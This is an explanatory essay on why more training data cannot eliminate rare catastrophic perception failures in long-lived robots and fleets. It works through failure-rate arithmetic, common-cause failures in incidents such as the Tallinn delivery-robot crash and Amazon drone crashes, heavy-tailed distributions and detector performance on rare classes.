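# Rare catastrophic failures over a robot's lifetime, and why more training data does not remove them

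## Robot perception, training data and the claim to be tested

A robot's perception system consists of the sensors and software that estimate which objects are around it, where they are, how they are moving and which space is free to drive into. The robot's later decisions depend on these estimates. For delivery robots, driverless taxis and household machines, engineers mostly train a model on recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand for recognising a person or a kerb. The model tends to work well in situations that resemble the examples and less reliably in unfamiliar ones, which a robot that works for years will eventually encounter. In a few of those unfamiliar situations, a mistake can kill or injure someone.

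The usual remedy is more training data, and systems trained on more and better-chosen examples generally do fail less often. A well-known argument holds that some catastrophic failures will still remain, however large the training set grows. This argument is only about whether data can eliminate failures, and it would be false to claim that data cannot reduce them.

### From sensor readings to objects and free space

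*A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three common sensors with different weaknesses. Cameras record colour, shape and texture but work less well at night and in fog or rain. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional cloud of points, but the points are sparse and bad weather degrades them. Radar uses radio waves, keeps working in bad weather and measures speed directly, but its points are even sparser and trace outlines poorly. Builders therefore combine sensors. Starship's help page, *What can we help you with?*, lists twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar on its pavement delivery robots.

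These readings do not identify objects. A robot's sensors may detect something 10 metres away without identifying it as a pedestrian, a bicycle or an animal, as Starship explained in Robotics & Automation News (2018). A neural network, a model with very many adjustable values, supplies the category. Its output can take several forms. Object detection gives a box with a category, position, size and heading. Segmentation labels every pixel. Depth estimation gives distances across the image. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the robot into small cubes and predicts whether each one is full, and of what. Free space is whatever the system predicts to be empty, so if it misses a person, it can mark that person's location as a clear path.

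Each detection comes with a confidence score, and an engineer chooses the score above which the robot treats a detection as real. Raising this threshold makes the robot brake less often for objects that aren't there, but it also makes the robot miss more people.

The rest of the robot's software uses the output of perception. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone in which perception feeds a module that predicts how others will move, followed by a planner and then the controls. It contrasts the drone with a household robot arm in which a single network turns observations straight into actions. This "end-to-end" design may have no list of objects to inspect, but if the network fails to respond to a child's hand, the failure is in practice the same as not detecting it.

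### Training, testing and operation

Training starts from N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), in which x is a sensor reading and y the correct answer, often a box that a person has drawn or checked. The model is a function f with adjustable values θ, and training looks for values that make the average error small:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L is a penalty for wrong answers, and the sum covers only the examples. The model's behaviour on any other input depends on generalisation, meaning whether the patterns that fit the examples also hold outside them.

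To measure that, engineers keep some data out of training. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) assembled 24,326 images of things that a pedestrian might walk into, in 25 classes. They used 19,186 for training, 3,511 for validation (checking progress during training) and 1,629 for the final test. The six detectors they trained are small, with roughly two to three million adjustable values each. They preferred to measure recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. The images are for systems that warn people with phones, but a pavement robot has a similar detection problem.

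A test set normally comes from the same collection as the training set, but operating data come from wherever the robot goes and can differ from that collection in several ways. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. A subtler difference is that engineers shuffle training images from many trips and kinds of weather, whereas a single trip usually has one kind of weather. Errors that look scattered in a test may therefore occur one after another on the road.

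Adding night images to the training data can largely fix a model's poor performance at night. Poor performance on rare inputs is harder to fix. Sinha and colleagues note briefly that a model may do badly on such inputs even when training and operation follow exactly the same distribution, because a finite sample contains too few of them. This can happen even when the data were collected carefully.

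Data collectors can include rare situations more often than they occur in the world. Zandi and colleagues went out to photograph fire hydrants and deliberately kept rare classes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a driving data set from the robotaxi company Waymo, consists of 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, chosen to show situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, such as construction zones during a marathon and pedestrians falling off scooters. This kind of selection greatly increases the share of rare situations in the data, but it still requires someone who knows what to look for, or recordings that already contain it.

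### Years of operation in places nobody fully specified

A factory robot can work behind a fence in a space its engineers have measured, but a robot with life-long autonomy works for years among people, without continuous supervision, in changing surroundings that its designers did not choose. McClure (2026) reports in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that delivery robots now run mostly on their own, with people stepping in when needed, but that broken pavements and unexpected construction still cause them trouble. Sinha and colleagues point out that designers generally cannot identify every feature of the environment that affects a learned component. Household robots have the same problem indoors, since pots, pans and clothes differ between homes and between countries.

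Long operation also produces data. A company can deploy its robots, record what happens, retrain the model and deploy again. But fleets produce far more data than anyone can store or label, so the company has to choose what to keep. Sinha and colleagues also warn that collecting more data can bring diminishing returns.

In an invented example, a pavement delivery robot works 10 hours a day, 300 days a year, for 5 years, or 15,000 hours in total. It is one of 10,000 identical robots running the same perception software. That fleet is larger than today's, but not absurdly so. estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that Starship has 2,700 robots in 270 locations, which together make 100,000 road crossings a day. Each robot therefore averages about 37 crossings a day, any of which could be unusual.

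### The terms, and an accident in Tallinn

On Monday 26 October 2026, at about six in the evening, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, but the bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Several passengers fell, and up to nine were injured, according to the city's transport company, quoted in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Pepe Aaviksoo, chief operating officer of Starship, which developed the robot, blamed a failure to interpret the signals. He suggested in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked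 properly, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay in hardware.

A *perception failure* occurs when a robot's sensors and software represent its surroundings incorrectly. If the company's explanation is right, the misread signal in Tallinn was a perception failure, but the police still had to establish the circumstances.

A *catastrophic event* causes death, serious injury or comparable irreversible loss. A fall on a bus would count if it broke someone's hip, but not if it only caused bruises. The cyclist's broken shoulder that McClure reports would also count, though it may not have involved a perception failure.

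A *situation type* is a class of situations similar enough that a perception system that handles one will usually handle the others. An example might be a red signal at night with a bright advertisement directly behind it. The boundaries between types depend on the system as well as on the world. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that are tilted, half hidden, shown on an LED panel, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A person may see all of these simply as stop signs, but for a given model they could be anywhere from one to five situation types.

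*Exposure* is the amount of operation, in hours, miles or encounters, over which failures can occur. Starship said its robots had successfully passed the same Tallinn crossing more than 4,000 times (Rhein-Zeitung, *Estland*, 2026), which is exposure at one place. The billboard and the signals were presumably there on many of the earlier evenings, so it is unclear what made this pass different.

The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a robot is approved. For example, a robot might be approved for the pavements and signalled crossings of one city, by day and night, but not in snow. Such an approval specifies broad conditions and cannot list every situation type that may occur within them. The approval in this example would cover a dark October evening at a familiar crossing.

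An *edge case* is a situation missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it unusual. This definition follows Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or around construction sites, where such clothing is common. Koopman also counts new combinations of ordinary things as edge cases. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but a car should respond quite differently to each.

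Koopman also holds that any mistake not due to faulty equipment is by definition an encounter with an edge case. That definition is better avoided here, because no evidence could then count against the claim that the remaining failures are edge cases. Whether a situation is rare in the data needs to be established separately from whether the system fails on it.

### Rare, hard to perceive and severe

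When people discuss edge cases, they often conflate three properties. A situation can be rare, it can be hard to perceive, and a mistake in it can have severe consequences, but any of these can be true without the others.

Rarity and difficulty are fairly easy to tell apart in the pavement images of Zandi and colleagues. The table gives the number of labelled boxes in the training set and the range of recall across the six detectors.

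| Class | Training boxes | Test boxes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire hydrant | 205 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Dustbin | 1,351 | 45 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Person | 7,609 | 320 | 0.76–0.86 |

Every detector found all the hydrants, although they were among the scarcest objects in the data. The detectors missed about a third of the dustbins, which were more than six times as common, perhaps because dustbins come in many shapes. The hydrant result deserves some suspicion, because a detector that missed one hydrant in nine on average would still find all 25 about one time in twenty. All the hydrant images also came from the team's own photography, and the team accepted a set of photographs only after confirming that a small detector could learn the class. The result is therefore evidence that a rare class can be easy to detect, but not that rare classes usually are.

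The severity of a failure depends on what the robot is doing at the time. Sinha and colleagues contrast a drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. The second drone crashes, even though the bird is probably the more unusual input.

Koopman's rule is that in life-critical systems risk matters more than frequency, and a little notation shows how the properties combine. For situation type i, let pᵢ be the chance that a given encounter is of that type, qᵢ the chance that the perception system fails dangerously in it, and sᵢ the chance that such a failure ends in a catastrophic event. The expected number of catastrophic events per encounter is then

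r = Σ pᵢ qᵢ sᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common type of encounter makes up one encounter in ten, that the system fails in one of every 100,000 encounters of this type, and that one in a hundred of those failures is catastrophic. This type contributes 1 in 100 million to r. Suppose also that a rare type occurs once in a million encounters, that the system fails in half of them, and that a tenth of those failures are catastrophic. The rare type contributes 5 in 100 million, five times as much, but a test on 100,000 random encounters would probably contain no instance of it.

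Training data mainly affect qᵢ. Narrowing the operating domain can reduce some pᵢ to zero, and low speed, soft bumpers or a remote operator can lower sᵢ.

### The claim

The argument has four premises.

1. Exposure over a robot's life, and across a fleet, is long enough for very rare events to occur.
2. Dangerous situations are spread over a very large number of rare types (the distribution of types has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that the rare types together keep substantial probability).
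3. Any data set is finite, and its collectors gather it largely as the world delivers it.
4. The system fails dangerously on some types that it has not seen or has not learned.

The conclusion is that some catastrophic failures remain at any data size.

Versions of this claim have been around for years. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that massive data sets were not enough, since models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data were still not robust to rare road scenarios. That finding was about the systems of the time, and by itself it is weak evidence that no amount of data would be enough. Koopman comes closer to the general claim when he writes that the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite. He does not conclude that data are useless. He thinks safety depends on whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the residual risk,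 and that robotaxis are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all.

In the notation above, let rₙ be the value of r after training on n examples. The conclusion requires rₙ to be greater than zero for every finite n. The rate can keep falling towards zero while staying positive at every step, so more training data can reduce it without eliminating it. Premises 2 to 4 are meant to show that rₙ stays above zero. Premise 1 links the rate to the number of catastrophic events, because the expected number over M encounters is M × rₙ, and M may be enormous.

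The argument depends heavily on premise 4. An unseen type is harmless if the system generalises to it correctly, so even a long list of unseen types does not establish the conclusion without some reason to expect dangerous failures among them. The word "largely" in premise 3 allows for data that engineers select or simulate on purpose. The word "some" in the conclusion covers any rate from one death in a billion robot-hours to one death a week.

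## How small failure rates add up over a robot's life and across a fleet

Premise 1 of the argument is that robots operate long enough for very rare events to occur. Whether this is true depends on how rare the events are and how much the robots operate, and a short calculation combines the two.

### The chance of at least one event

Suppose that a robot goes through n encounters and that each has the same chance p of ending in a catastrophic event. A single encounter passes safely with chance 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds in the others, all n pass safely with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

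P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers often work with a rate per hour instead. Let λ be the average number of events per hour of operation and T the number of hours. Divide T into n short slices, each with a chance λT/n of containing an event. The chance that no slice contains one is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter (e is about 2.718). For a constant rate, then,

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

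When np equals λT, the formulas give nearly the same result if p is small. For 1,000 encounters with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, they give 63.23% and 63.21%. For two encounters with a 1 in 2 chance each, they give 75% and 63%, because under a constant rate a single stretch of time can contain several events. When np is far below 1, both formulas give roughly np, so an engineer can add the individual chances together.

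### The delivery robot and its fleet

The delivery robot in the invented example works 15,000 hours over its life, and its fleet of 10,000 robots works 150 million hours in total. The table shows how various rates of catastrophic perception failure would affect the robot and the fleet, assuming that the rate is constant and the robots fail independently.

| Rate | One robot's lifetime chance | Events expected in the fleet | Chance of at least one in the fleet |
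|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 1.5% | 150 | practically certain |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 0.15% | 15 | practically certain |
| 1 per 150 million hours | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 per billion hours | 0.0015% | 0.15 | 14% |

At one event per million hours, more than 98% of robots would retire without causing one, and anyone who watched a single robot would probably conclude that it was safe. But the fleet would cause about 30 events a year, or one every 12 days.

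To expect fewer than one event in its whole life, the fleet needs a rate below about 7 per billion hours. Even then it would be more likely than not to have at least one. For a 95% chance of none, the rate has to be about one event in 3 billion hours. (Confirming even the easier target by failure-free operation alone would take about three times as many hours as the fleet will ever work.)

The same calculation can be done per crossing. Starship's robots make about 100,000 road crossings a day, or about 36 million a year. If one crossing in a million ended in a catastrophic event, the fleet would have about 36 such events a year, while a rate of one in a billion would mean one event in about 27 years.

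So premise 1 is weak for a single robot and strong for a large fleet, unless the failure rate is extremely low. The rate could be above zero and still so low that a given fleet will most likely never have a catastrophic failure. In that case, "cannot eliminate" would be true but would matter little in practice.

### Why images are the wrong thing to count

Suppose the robot's perception system analyses 10 images a second. Over 15,000 hours it analyses 540 million images, so even with 99.9999% accuracy it gets about 540 wrong. We can infer very little about danger from that count.

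Most of the errors are harmless. If the detector misses a parked bicycle on the far side of the road, the robot still drives as it should. Errors also come in runs, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. If the 540 errors occur singly, each leaves a gap of a tenth of a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 centimetres in that time, and software that tracks objects from one image to the next can usually fill the gap. If the errors come instead in 18 runs of 30 images, accuracy per image is still 99.9999%, but the robot fails to see something for three seconds at a time and covers 4.5 metres during each run.

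Treating images as independent can also make a system look far too safe. Suppose a detector misses people in one image out of ten, and each person stays in view for 30 images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. But the early system in Koopman's example had trouble with bright yellow clothing, and the cause lasted as long as the clothing was in view. If one person in ten wears something the detector can never handle, and it always finds the other nine, it still misses people in one image out of ten, but it misses one person in ten in all 30 images.

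The better unit is the encounter. An encounter begins when the robot comes close enough to a person, vehicle or obstacle to need to respond, and it ends when the robot has passed. An encounter ends in catastrophe only if several things go wrong in turn:

events per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a miss × chance of no recovery × chance of severe harm

A miss means that the robot fails to detect the person in time. Recovery might come from a late detection, a bumper, a remote operator or the person stepping aside. With invented figures chosen to give one event per million hours, the chain looks like this:

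| Stage | Invented figure | One robot's life | Fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot must respond to a person | 5 times an hour | 75,000 | 750 million |
| It misses the person | 1 in 100,000 | 0.75 | 7,500 |
| Nothing makes up for the miss | 1 in 5 | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| The person suffers severe harm | 1 in 10 | 0.015 | 150 |

Each chance applies only to the encounters that reach that stage, and multiplying overall averages instead can give a badly wrong result. In darkness, for example, a robot may miss pedestrians more often, and pedestrians may also be slower to notice the robot. The chance of recovery after a miss is then lower than the overall chance of recovery. A backup sensor that fails in the same conditions as the main one creates the same problem.

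An attempt at recovery can also cause the damage. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception system misclassified the situation, and the planner then started to pull over when the car should have stayed still.

Far more data exist for the early stages of the chain than for the last one. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) tried to get a robot to predict its own navigation failures. Catastrophic failures are too rare to train a network on directly, so they split the task between two networks. One learned to predict where the robot's depth estimates would be wrong, which a better depth camera could check automatically. The other learned which of those errors lead to which class of failure. In their experiments,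 the robot had over 80% fewer navigation failures than with planners that relied only on records of past failures.

Rabiee and colleagues sort failures by severity and observe that a single class can have many causes. Collisions, for instance, can result from smooth surfaces, small objects, hidden objects or misjudged terrain. Designers can list the classes fairly easily, but there are far more causes, and they differ from place to place.

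### Rates that change with time and place

A robot's failure rate is unlikely to stay the same for five years. The formula still works if we replace λT with the sum of the rates over all the hours worked. Suppose the rate is 0.5 per million hours for four years and rises to 3 per million in the fifth. The sum is 0.015 and the lifetime chance is 1.5%, the same as before. But a company that measured the rate in the first year and assumed it would stay constant would have predicted half that chance.

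Ageing is one reason a robot's failure rate can rise. Lenses get scratched, and knocks can push a camera out of alignment with the other sensors. The perception model then receives images slightly different from those it was trained on, even though the street has not changed. Regular inspection and recalibration can prevent much of this.

A software update can change a robot's failure rate overnight. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed, without hurting anyone, while returning to a landing pad at a test range in Oregon. One cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), and the other did so four minutes later at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Their lidar readings had led the software to conclude that they had already landed. The US National Transportation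 Safety Board (NTSB) blamed one of the crashes on "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

Rain's role is less clear. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported light rain and wrote that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Bloomberg also reported that the previous model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and rejected the assumption that keeping the old system would have prevented an accident.

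Regardless of the weather, the crashes weaken any estimate that relies on flights from before the update, because those flights used a different version of the software. A company can rerun old recordings through a new version to check whether it has lost any abilities, but the recordings contain only situations that the company's robots have already met.

A change of place can have a similar effect. FLYING reports that after Amazon began flying drones in the Arizona desert, it discovered that dust could interfere with their altitude sensors. Amazon paused commercial service in January 2025 and resumed in April. A change of season can also affect a robot that never leaves its city, since its first winter brings low sun, snow and long hours of darkness.

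*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) is an early record of how robot failure rates vary. It covers 104 days of operation, in 43 continuous runs, by wheeled robots in an office in England and a care home in Vienna. A run ended when the system failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in unasked. In 2014 there were 36 runs in about 42 days. In 2015, after the team had made its software more robust, there were seven runs in about 62 days, and the longest lasted 28 days. The average run was therefore nearly eight times as long in 2015, with the same type of robot in the same two settings.

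Most runs ended because of software or hardware faults rather than perception errors. Crashes and deadlocks in the early software caused most of the failures in 2014. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched off the robot, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, and four ended because of faults in other software or hardware. The 28-day run ended because the motors stopped responding to commands.

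Smaller failures were much more common, and they clustered in time and place. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures such as a pressed bumper or a blocked path. Only 900 succeeded, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre. The unsuccessful attempts often came in long sequences. Robots stuck on carpet tried to free themselves 263 times and succeeded 16 times. In the office, the successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks. The software also recorded which routes had caused trouble and learned to use others more often, so experience in one building could lower the failure rate there.

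The STRANDS robots worked for a total of only about 2,500 hours. At a rate of one catastrophic event per million hours, we would expect 0.0025 events in that time, so 2,500 hours is too few to estimate how often such events happen. The length of each run also matters. Hawes and colleagues compare their robots with the four CoBots, which logged about 1,280 hours in 3,199 runs averaging less than half an hour each, too short for a fault that takes several days of running to develop.

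A fleet's average can also hide differences between places. Suppose that half the delivery robots work in easy districts at 0.1 events per million hours and half in difficult ones at 1.9. The expected total for the fleet is still 150 events, but a robot's lifetime chance is 0.15% in an easy district and 2.8% in a difficult one. The difference can be much larger for a reproducible failure, which recurs whenever the same kind of situation does. A robot whose route passes a confusing billboard every evening may fail there repeatedly, while thousands of identical robots elsewhere never do.

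### When many robots fail together

When all the robots in a fleet run the same software version, several can fail for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman, interviewed by Yoshida, says that human drivers all react a little differently, whereas computer drivers react in the same way. A situation that one computer driver can't handle can therefore also cause the others that meet it to fail.

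This changes the timing of events but not their expected number. Expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent, so 10,000 robots with 0.015 expected events each still have 150 expected events in total. If events arrive in groups of ten, the expected number of bad days is 15, with ten events on each.

Grouping also makes a clean record more likely. If the expected number of events over a fleet's whole life is one and its robots fail independently, the fleet has a 37% chance of never having an event. If events come only in groups of ten, the expected number of groups is 0.1, and the chance of no events is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The average danger is the same in both cases, but the fleet with grouped events will usually look safer until a group occurs.

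The Oregon drones, which failed four minutes apart after the same update, are a small example. Two more MK30s hit a single crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the board's records, gives a timeline. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 and found no obstruction. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was due around midday. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator said the boom was about 197 feet high. One drone struck the crane at 9:49, and the operator was still looking into the impact when the second struck at 9:58.

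The record does not give a cause, and it is unclear what either drone's sensors detected. But any out-of-date information about the area would have been out of date for every drone on that route. Nine minutes was evidently too short for anyone to warn the second drone. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reported for Reuters that the batteries caught fire, nobody was injured, and Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day.

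The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 affected a much larger fleet. Nearly a third of the city lost power and traffic lights went dark along major routes, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the company said in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. So many cars did this at once that a backlog built up, and slow responses added to the congestion, according to the company's statement as reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Some cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*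 (2025).

The recovery stage of the chain failed here. This was not a mass perception failure, because the cars coped with most of the dark signals, and a traffic jam is not a catastrophic event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of operators can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives two. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait half an hour. A chance of recovery measured on ordinary days would be far too high for this situation, because cars do not normally have to queue for help.

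The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to images of this and notes that clearing the cars may require moving particular ones first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. In his interview with Yoshida, Koopman says that if 98% of vehicles handle a city-wide emergency correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same time.

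Shared software also helps, because one repair can reach every vehicle. Waymo announced a fleet-wide update within days of the power cut. A company can release an update to a few robots first, to catch new faults before they reach the whole fleet.

### When a few events do most of the harm

So far we have counted every catastrophic event equally, although the definition includes both a broken hip and a fire that kills 20 people. The harm from a mistake also depends on who happens to be nearby, as in Tallinn, where the people hurt were bus passengers.

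To allow for this, let λᵢ be the rate of hazard i and Lᵢ the average loss when it occurs. The expected loss over T hours is

H = T × Σ λᵢLᵢ

The chance that hazard i never occurs in that time is e^(−λᵢT), which does not depend on Lᵢ. A hazard can therefore contribute most of the expected loss and still be absent from the record.

Suppose that the delivery fleet has two deadly hazards, again with invented numbers. Collisions that kill one person occur once in 150 million hours, so the expected number of deaths from them over the fleet's life is one. Accidents that kill 20 people, perhaps through a battery fire in a care home, occur once in a billion hours. The expected number of these accidents is 0.15, so the expected number of deaths from them is three, three times as many as from collisions. Yet there is an 86% chance that the company would retire its last robot without ever having seen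 such an accident.

Near misses can help here because they are more common than the accidents they resemble. A company that investigates every overheated battery has more evidence than one that waits for a fire. But a near miss helps only if it has the same cause as the accident and someone recognises what it might have led to.

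## What heavy-tailed means, and whether hazards are distributed that way

Premise 2 of the argument is that dangerous situations come in very many rare types, which form a heavy tail. "Heavy tail" has an exact meaning in probability theory, but people who work on robot safety also use it in several looser ways, and evidence for one meaning is not always evidence for another.

### Tails that fall more slowly than every exponential

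The tail of a random variable X is the chance P(X > x) that X exceeds some large value x. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls X heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The factor e^(sx) grows exponentially at a rate s, which can be any positive number, however small. If the product of this factor and the tail probability still goes to infinity for every s, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

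An exponential distribution with a mean of 2 has the tail e^(−x/2). Multiplying this by e^(sx) with s = 1/4 gives e^(−x/4), which goes to zero as x grows, so the distribution is not heavy-tailed. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, or power law, whose tail is (x_min/x)^α. With x_min = 1 and α = 2, it also has a mean of 2, but its tail is 1/x², and e^(sx)/x² goes to infinity for every s > 0.

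| x | Exponential: chance of exceeding x | Pareto: chance of exceeding x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 40 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |

At moderate values, the exponential distribution has the larger tail probability. Further out, the Pareto distribution does, because doubling x divides its tail probability by four but squares the exponential's.

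The definition concerns how fast the tail falls, so a heavy tail can contain very little probability. For example, a variable that is zero except once in a trillion draws, when it follows a Pareto distribution, is heavy-tailed, but for most purposes we could neglect it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) write in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that events in heavy tails cannot be neglected because they are not exponentially bounded, which doesn't quite follow. Premise 2 therefore also requires the rare types to have substantial probability in total.

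### Ranking situation types by frequency

Situation types are not numbers, so to speak of their tail we first have to rank them from the most common to the least common. Zipf's law says that the type with rank i has probability

pᵢ = C × i^(−b), with b > 1

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (With b at or below 1, the sum over an endless list of types would be infinite, and no such constant would exist.) If we pick an encounter at random and note the rank R of its type, then for large k

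P(R > k) ≈ C × k^(1−b) / (b − 1)

This is a Pareto tail with α = b − 1, so Zipf's law is heavy-tailed in the exact sense.

If b is 1.5, C is about 0.38, so the most common type accounts for 38% of encounters. Type number one million occurs once in 2.6 billion encounters, but all the types beyond it together account for one encounter in 1,300. The delivery fleet in the invented example has to respond to a person 750 million times. It would probably never meet type number one million, but it would have about 570,000 encounters with even rarer types. If each type were instead 10% less common than the one before, the types beyond rank 1,000 would have practically no probability.

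A heavy tail of severity is a separate property, which concerns the size of the loss when an accident happens. Wierman illustrates its effect on a total with a classroom example. If the heights of 50 students add up to an unusually large number, many of them are probably a little tall, but if their Instagram followers add up to a million, one student is probably a celebrity. The total harm from a fleet could follow either pattern, regardless of how many situation types there are. All of it might come from one well-understood cause, such as battery fires of very different sizes, or 100,000 different causes might each injure one person. More varied training data would help much more in the second case.

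Class imbalance is also different from a heavy tail. *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (Peri, 2026) reports that the most common class in nuScenes, a public driving data set with 18 classes, has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the least common. In Argoverse 2, which has 26 classes, the ratio is 2,500. But the people who label the data decide what the classes are, so the list is fixed and no class can turn out to be missing from it. A company that needs more examples of a rare class, such as pushchairs, can go out and film them.

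### Ordinary features in rare combinations

The main reason to expect a long list of situation types is that the features of a scene can combine in many ways. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch consider a single intersection. A rough description covers the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. A perception system that uses camera images must also handle differences in lighting, weather, colour and texture, and at that level of detail the number of combinations is practically infinite.

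A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly this happens. Suppose ten independent features, such as clothing, posture, lighting and weather, describe an encounter with a person. Each feature has one usual value, with a probability of 80%, and four less usual values, with a probability of 5% each. No single value is rare, but there are about 9.8 million possible combinations. About one encounter in eight has four or more of the less usual values, yet any particular combination of that kind occurs on average at most once in 610,000 encounters.

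Rare combinations matter only if the perception system can't handle them by handling each feature separately. In Koopman's example of the two stop signs, it can't. Any good training set includes the sign, the pole and the person. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian who is touching the pole cross, and then go. At the construction worker's portable sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". High-visibility clothing and a visible construction site would be clues, but not everyone wears the clothing, and the site may be round the corner. There are further versions near schools: a stop paddle that a crossing guard holds out or lets hang, a bus's stop sign that is extended or folded back, and a pupil with a stop sign printed on a backpack.

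Some of Koopman's other examples, such as Halloween, foot races and the first day of school, are rare per mile but easy to foresee, so developers can prepare for them from a calendar. New types of hazard also appear over time. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

Multiplying the frequencies of many independent features tends to produce a roughly lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed by the exact definition but is not a power law like Zipf's law. In the model above, the frequency of a combination is a product of ten factors, so its logarithm is a sum of ten terms. Sums of many independent terms are roughly normal, and a variable whose logarithm is normal is called lognormal. Wierman uses this reasoning to explain why multiplication so often produces heavy tails. Real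 features, however, are not independent. Umbrellas go with rain, and few people carry a snow shovel in July, so many of the possible combinations never occur.

### How well detectors handle rare classes

Peri retrained several detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes and grouped the classes by number of labelled objects: more than 50,000, 5,000 to 50,000, and fewer than 5,000. The usual nuScenes test does not score most of the rare classes separately. It leaves out pushchairs and debris, and it counts children and police officers as pedestrians, most of whom are ordinary adults.

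The scores below are average precision, a measure that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Many examples | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (FCOS3D) | 39.0 | 23.3 | 2.9 |
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| Lidar, improved training, camera check | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |

Every detector's score falls steeply from left to right. The first retrained version of the lidar detector scored 0.1 each for children and pushchairs.

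Scarcity of examples is probably not the only cause. Small objects reflect few lidar pulses, and Peri writes that even people cannot recognise some of the rare objects from lidar points alone. The detector in the last row of the table learned broader categories alongside the fine ones (a child is also a pedestrian and an object) and discarded lidar detections with no camera detection nearby. It scored 31.6 for pushchairs and 5.3 for children, without any additional driving data. So a large part of the poor performance on pushchairs came from the sensor and how the system used it.

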